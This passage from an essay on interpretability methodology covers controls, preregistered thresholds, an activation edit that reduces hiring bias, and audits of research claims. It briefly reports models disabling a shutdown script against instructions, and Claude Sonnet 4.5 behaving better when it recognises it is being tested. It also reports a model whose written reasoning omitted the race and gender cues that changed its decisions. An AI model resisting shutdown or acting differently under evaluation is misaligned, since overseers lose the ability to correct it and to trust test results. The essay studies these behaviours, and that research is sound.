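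A control can also be too easy to reveal a method's weakness. One type of sparse autoencoder recovered only 43% of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

Evaluation scores also need controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes autoencoders with random weights or shuffled directions, and an oracle built from the true features. If a benchmark cannot distinguish the oracle from the randomized or shuffled versions, its ranking of ordinary autoencoders is little evidence of which ones are better.

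### Whether current causal claims can fail

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many causal interpretations are still not falsifiable, even though they are based on interventions. Changing a proposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change may work on one input but fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. They conclude that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

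One example from Lee and colleagues is a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine article could detect either doctors or men. No test on similar data can separate these two interpretations, but they predict different activity for a woman who is a doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretations to predict behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find them.

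Lee and colleagues also rate four families of method for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and judge that none meets all three standards. The ratings are summary judgements with no scoring procedure, and they omit activation patching and circuit analysis. The case against unstable units is better supported. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found on chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text.

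Researchers can fix the lack of failure criteria now by setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) did this and credits the thresholds with some of its most useful findings. One was that, late in training, the estimates from attribution patching ran opposite to the measured effects of patching. Thresholds should take account of the null models, because 90% accuracy is a poor standard if random networks also reach it. Lin and Liu also point out that passing a test does not rule out rival explanations.

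Unstable units are a harder problem, because better reporting cannot make a feature behave consistently. A researcher can limit her claim to one layer and one kind of text, such as film reviews, and then test whether it extends further. If the effect disappears on product reviews, the general claim is false but the claim about film reviews still stands. But if she narrows the claim after every failure until it covers only the inputs on which it worked, no result can refute it. So she has to fix the range of inputs and the threshold before she runs the test.

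## Choosing a method and fixing the plan before the analysis

A researcher can set a sensible threshold only if she knows what the result is for. A gap of three percentage points between men and women on a shortlist may not interest someone who studies how models represent gender, but it could decide whether an employer keeps using a model. It is therefore best to start from the decision and choose the method later:

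1. Name the decision that the result will serve. An employer who has to keep or drop a screening model needs different evidence from an engineer who has to repair it.
2. Write down the weakest claim that would settle the decision. A stronger claim needs more evidence and can fail in more ways.
3. Choose the notion of interpretability that tests this claim: attribution, intervention, geometry or circuit analysis.
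4. Check the access. Some studies need only the model's outputs. Others need gradients, stored activations, or the ability to change activations during a run.
5. Estimate the cost, including the controls and the hours of human analysis. If the study is too expensive, weaken the claim. Keeping the claim and switching to a cheaper method would leave the claim untested.
6. State the result that would change the decision. If no result would, there is no reason to run the study.

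### When changing the input is enough

The third step can end with no internal analysis. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team, describes an experiment in which models solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The prompt included a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the work was finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this behaviour was misaligned or had a harmless explanation.

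The researchers began with the simplest method, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation. They call this approach method minimalism, which means trying prompting and other simple methods first and using complex ones only when those fail. They admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards more exciting techniques.

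Studying outputs alone is not enough if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. On Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

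That study combined two notions, since the researchers found a direction by comparing activations and then intervened on it. A researcher has to combine notions whenever parts of her claim could be false separately. "The model encodes gender along this direction and uses it to score applicants" is false if the direction does not predict gender or if changing it does not affect the scores. Testing a claim about a route requires interventions to show which components matter, and usually a geometric analysis to show what information they pass on.

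### Four questions about a hiring model

Suppose an employer asks whether a language model that scores job applications uses the applicant's gender. The simplest version of this question can be answered from the model's outputs alone. A researcher makes two copies of each application, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's, and compares the scores. She should use many names, because any two names can also differ in the age or social class they suggest.

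Other wordings of the question lead to different studies.

| Question | Study | Access | Result that would count against a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the words that signal gender move this applicant's score? | Attribution, with a gender-neutral version of the application as the baseline | Outputs, or gradients | Replacing the name and pronouns leaves the score unchanged |
| Is gender decodable? | Probe, tested on names it was not trained on | Stored activations | Accuracy is close to guessing |
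| Does removing gender information change who makes the shortlist? | Intervention on a gender direction | Changing activations during a run | The same people make the shortlist with and without the edit |
| Does gender reach the score by this route? | Circuit analysis | All components and their connections | Blocking the proposed route leaves the effect of gender intact |

Each study helps with a different decision. The first could help settle a complaint by one applicant. The second matters if the employer wants to share stored activations with a supplier and has promised not to reveal anyone's gender. It would not show that the model is biased, because the model may not use the gender information that a probe can decode. The third helps the employer decide whether to install an edit that removes this information. The fourth is useful to an engineer who wants to change one part of the model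 without affecting the rest.

The methods also differ in how much computation and labor they require. The paired comparison takes two model runs per application, while a probe takes one, plus a little training. A circuit study also takes many hours of human analysis.

### A study of hiring bias

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) begins with the paired comparison. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names and pronouns, and recorded how often each model recommended an interview. With simple prompts that warned against bias, four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt also gave a company's name and location and described its culture, the gap for one of them rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the study, the gaps favoured Black over White candidates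 and women over men.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed this, although it was enough in the shutdown experiment. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. At each layer, they computed the average activation for each of two groups on a separate, synthetic dataset. They scaled the difference between the averages and reduced it to a unit vector *u*. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*, the edit replaces every activation *v* with

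*v*′ = *v* − (*u*·*v* − *b*) *u*,

so that every applicant has the same neutral value in this direction. They applied one such edit for race and one for gender, at every layer and position. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit requires access to activations, so they could apply it to the open models but could only measure the bias of commercial ones such as GPT-4o.

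Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap even though the directions came from a different dataset. They acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region, but the result makes it less likely that the race direction encodes only names.

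The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's candidate acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would increase the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed something else too.

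Their study supports the claim that the edit narrows the gap. That is enough for someone deciding whether to use the edit, so they did not need to find a circuit.

### A one-page plan

Suppose the employer wants to install an edit of this kind for gender. The values below are invented, but a real plan should be just as explicit.

| Item | Fixed before the final run |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the employer installs the edit |
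| Claim | On new applications, the edit brings the shortlisting gap to within 2 percentage points of zero |
| Inputs | 2,000 applications, each in two versions that differ only in first name and pronouns |
| Metric | Share shortlisted with a woman's name minus share shortlisted with a man's name, at the employer's current cut-off score |
| Threshold | The whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −2 and +2 points |
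| Null | 19 edits of the same size in random directions, none of which may bring the gap as close to zero |
| Positive control | A copy of the model fine-tuned to favour men, with a gap of at least 10 points, which the edit must at least halve |
| Side effects | On applications without names or pronouns, the original and edited scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and the share shortlisted changes by at most 2 points |
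| Held-out set | None of the 2,000 applications, their occupations or the names in them were used to find the direction or choose the layers |

The researcher should check beforehand that the study is large enough for the threshold. Let *n* be the number of applications, *g* the gap, and *d* the share of applications for which the two versions get different outcomes. If the applications are independent, the standard error of the gap is

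√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*).

With *n* = 2,000, *d* = 0.04 and a gap near zero, the standard error is 0.45 points, so the interval extends about 0.9 points either way. A measured gap of up to 1.1 points would pass. With 200 applications, the interval would extend 2.8 points either way, and even a measured gap of zero would fail.

The main comparison takes 84,000 runs, 4,000 for each of the 21 conditions (the original model, the edit and 19 random edits). If none of the random edits does as well as the real one, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05.

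The plan should also fix what the researcher will conclude from each outcome.

| Outcome | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's interval lies within ±2 points | Names and pronouns have little effect on the shortlisting rate | No edit |
| The original model's interval lies partly inside and partly outside ±2 points | Unresolved | More applications, under a new plan |
| The original gap is clearly outside ±2 points, and the edit meets every condition | Resetting this direction removes most of the gap on applications like these | Install the edit |
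| The edit meets the threshold, but so does a random edit of equal size | The edit may work by disrupting the model in general | Do not install it |
| The edit meets the threshold but fails on side effects | The edit also changes the shortlist for reasons unrelated to gender | Do not install it |
| The edit misses the threshold | The edit has not been shown to close the gap | Stop using the model for shortlisting |

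The positive control matters mainly in the last case. If the edit worked on the fine-tuned copy but clearly failed on the employer's model, gender probably also reaches the score in some other way. If it failed on both, the direction may have been a poor one, and we would learn little from the study about how the employer's model uses gender.

Karvonen and Marks mainly compared the edited models with the originals. The random edits in this plan also test whether any disturbance of the same size would have narrowed the gap. Neither study would show that the edited model is fair. Both versions of an application could get the same score even if the model penalized career breaks, which are more common among women.

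### Exploration and confirmation

The researcher needs a candidate direction, a choice of layers and some idea of how large the gap is before she can write this plan. She gets these from exploratory work, in which she can try anything and look at the data repeatedly. Confirmatory work then tests a fixed claim on data that had no influence on the claim. If she tries 20 combinations of layer and metric and reports only the one that worked, as if she had planned it, her readers cannot correct for the other 19.

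An appendix by Karvonen and Marks shows how to report exploratory work. They wondered whether the internal features of a model that looked fair in simple settings could reveal that it would become biased in realistic ones. They used attribution patching to find the sparse-autoencoder features with the largest effect on the decision. Models with more race- or gender-related features among these seemed to show more bias later. But they had only a few models, and the analysis involved enough free choices that they worried about cherry-picking. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent. They therefore present the pattern as a suggestion for future research.

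Google DeepMind recommends a time limit for exploration, and its own team aims for two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for an objective test of what she has found. It is reasonable for her to choose the test after seeing her results, as long as she runs it on new data. In one project, researchers studying hallucinations found latents that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. When they steered the model with these latents, it made up answers where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or said it didn't know simple facts.

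### What thresholds set in advance can catch

Thresholds are useful only if claims can fail them. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against preregistered thresholds and rejected 13. Bugaud then used the main mechanism to make blind predictions about 300 new networks, with 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall.

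A threshold fixed in advance can also be too low. In *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, a method for reading facts out of a model got all 55 answers right and passed its registered threshold. The researchers then found that always guessing "French" would have scored 88.9% and passed too.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the May 2026 study whose thresholds showed that attribution patching had failed, trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets. It proposed a complete description of how the network worked, and that description had to meet four thresholds.

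| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between the network's outputs and the correct algorithm's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Largest mean squared difference between the described weights and the real ones | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

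The description failed the first test and passed the other three, but the paper points out that those passes mean nothing because they were guaranteed. The difference between the description and the network had to be zero because the description was built from the network's own weights. The two correlations were guaranteed by the method used to predict the effects. The original plan was to use attribution patching, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five networks. Integrated gradients then replaced it, and the completeness property of that method makes the prediction equal to the measured effect, apart from rounding.

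A plan has to fix how predictions are made as well as the threshold, and the researcher should check that a wrong explanation could fail the test. The plan should also list every later change. The paper calls a change in how the network was trained its "one deviation" from the original proposal, but it also reports a different predictor, a different kind of description and a tenth of the planned number of samples.

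The more informative tests used the first network to predict the effects of components in four others, trained from different random seeds. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold, although the networks behaved almost identically. A search for the reason showed that their activations differed mainly by a rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant average would, but after a single rotation it did nearly as well as on its own network. Similar results in nine Pythia models are stronger evidence, because the idea came from examining the original networks. The original claim still failed, because even after the best alignment the weights differed by about 280 times the threshold.

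### Audits and graded verdicts

A written plan also gives other people something to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. They stress that meeting the guidelines should not count as proof that a study is correct, because a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also accept that the platform would be of little use without many participants.

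Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code. The system compares the plan with the code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or another model. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. It found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the projects and at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion based on too little evidence, in 80%.

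Many of the failures were missing packages or errors in loading a model, and a project failed an item if any one of three automated runs failed it, so these figures do not mean that 93% of the findings were false. AI agents also produced most of the projects. The comparison between ways of reviewing is more useful. On reproducibility, the full system agreed with human experts on 81% of judgements, compared with 57% for a version that could read the code but not run it, and 26% for one that saw only the report. The full system found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had identified, and 51 others. However, the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one assessed each project.

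Comparing the plan with the code can reveal that a researcher replaced the planned method with one that gave a better result. This check was much weaker for the projects done by people, because Bai and colleagues had to reconstruct each plan from the finished paper. Filing the plan before the analysis would solve this problem.

Auditors also need a way to express partial support. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a guide published online, sorts claims about mechanisms into five levels:

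| Level | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same number |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient, specific to the behaviour and reasonably consistent across tests |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
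| Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, and a new quantitative prediction has succeeded |

Two further verdicts are "underdetermined", for claims that have equally good rivals, and "disconfirmed", for claims that the evidence contradicts. The weakest kind of evidence limits a claim's level, so a strong ablation result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit rates the causal evidence as only suggestive, with strong evidence for necessity and sufficiency but weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task.

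The levels suit some claims better than others. A claim about one of the two redundant units in the tiny network could never be rated higher than "proposed", because ablating that unit alone changes nothing, even though patching reveals its effect. A well-replicated finding that gender is decodable would also be rated at the lowest level, even if the researcher claimed only decodability. A verdict is useful only if it is given with the exact wording of the claim.

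### Whether success on a task should decide

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposes judging interpretability mainly by its results. They advise researchers to choose a goal, such as preventing models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that she had come closer to the goal. The proxy task can also test understanding, such as by having the researcher predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

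They argue mainly from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately these reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Reconstruction improved, but the team couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direction obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as autoencoder features.

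However, a method can succeed on the proxy for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review that broadly supports the approach, objects that it offers no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends testing on different data and looking for ways the proxy could fail.

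Suppose the edit to the hiring model removes only information about names and pronouns. It would pass the one-page plan, and so would an edit that removes gender information in general, but the two would give different results on an application whose only sign of gender is that the applicant captained a women's rowing team. A proxy can distinguish between two explanations only if it includes cases where they predict different results, as the college test did for race.

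The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result also needs careful interpretation. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it behave worse, so the absence of such remarks is a poor proxy for normal behaviour. The rise to 8% could also be partly a side effect of steering, a problem that Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Some researchers conclude that a deeper explanation is needed. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's position with that of Leo Gao, who defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He thinks this is the kind of understanding that will carry over when models change. His argument has force because no list of tests can cover every future model. But it is a prediction about circuits, and the evidence so far is not encouraging, since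 the same search often finds different circuits when the prompts or settings change slightly.

An employer with one model and a known range of applications should base her decision on success in well-chosen tests. If the supplier updates the model, she has to run the tests again. She could rely on an explanation instead only if it had already been used successfully for another task, predicting the effects of earlier updates.

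### Whether plans stifle discovery

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that planning research around its expected benefits draws people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. A similar objection applies to thresholds fixed before the analysis, because a researcher can set one only for a quantity she has already thought of.

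Google DeepMind's own account provides some evidence for this view. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Researchers on another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, and that most researchers need firmer limits.

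A researcher can fix the plan for the final test and still explore everything else, because the plan restricts only what she can claim from one set of data. The drawbacks are that she has to set data aside and spend time running the controls. This may not be worthwhile for a small exploratory project, and she can publish the result as a hypothesis instead. She can also report any unexpected finding from the final test as a hypothesis and test it on new data, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* did when its predictions failed.
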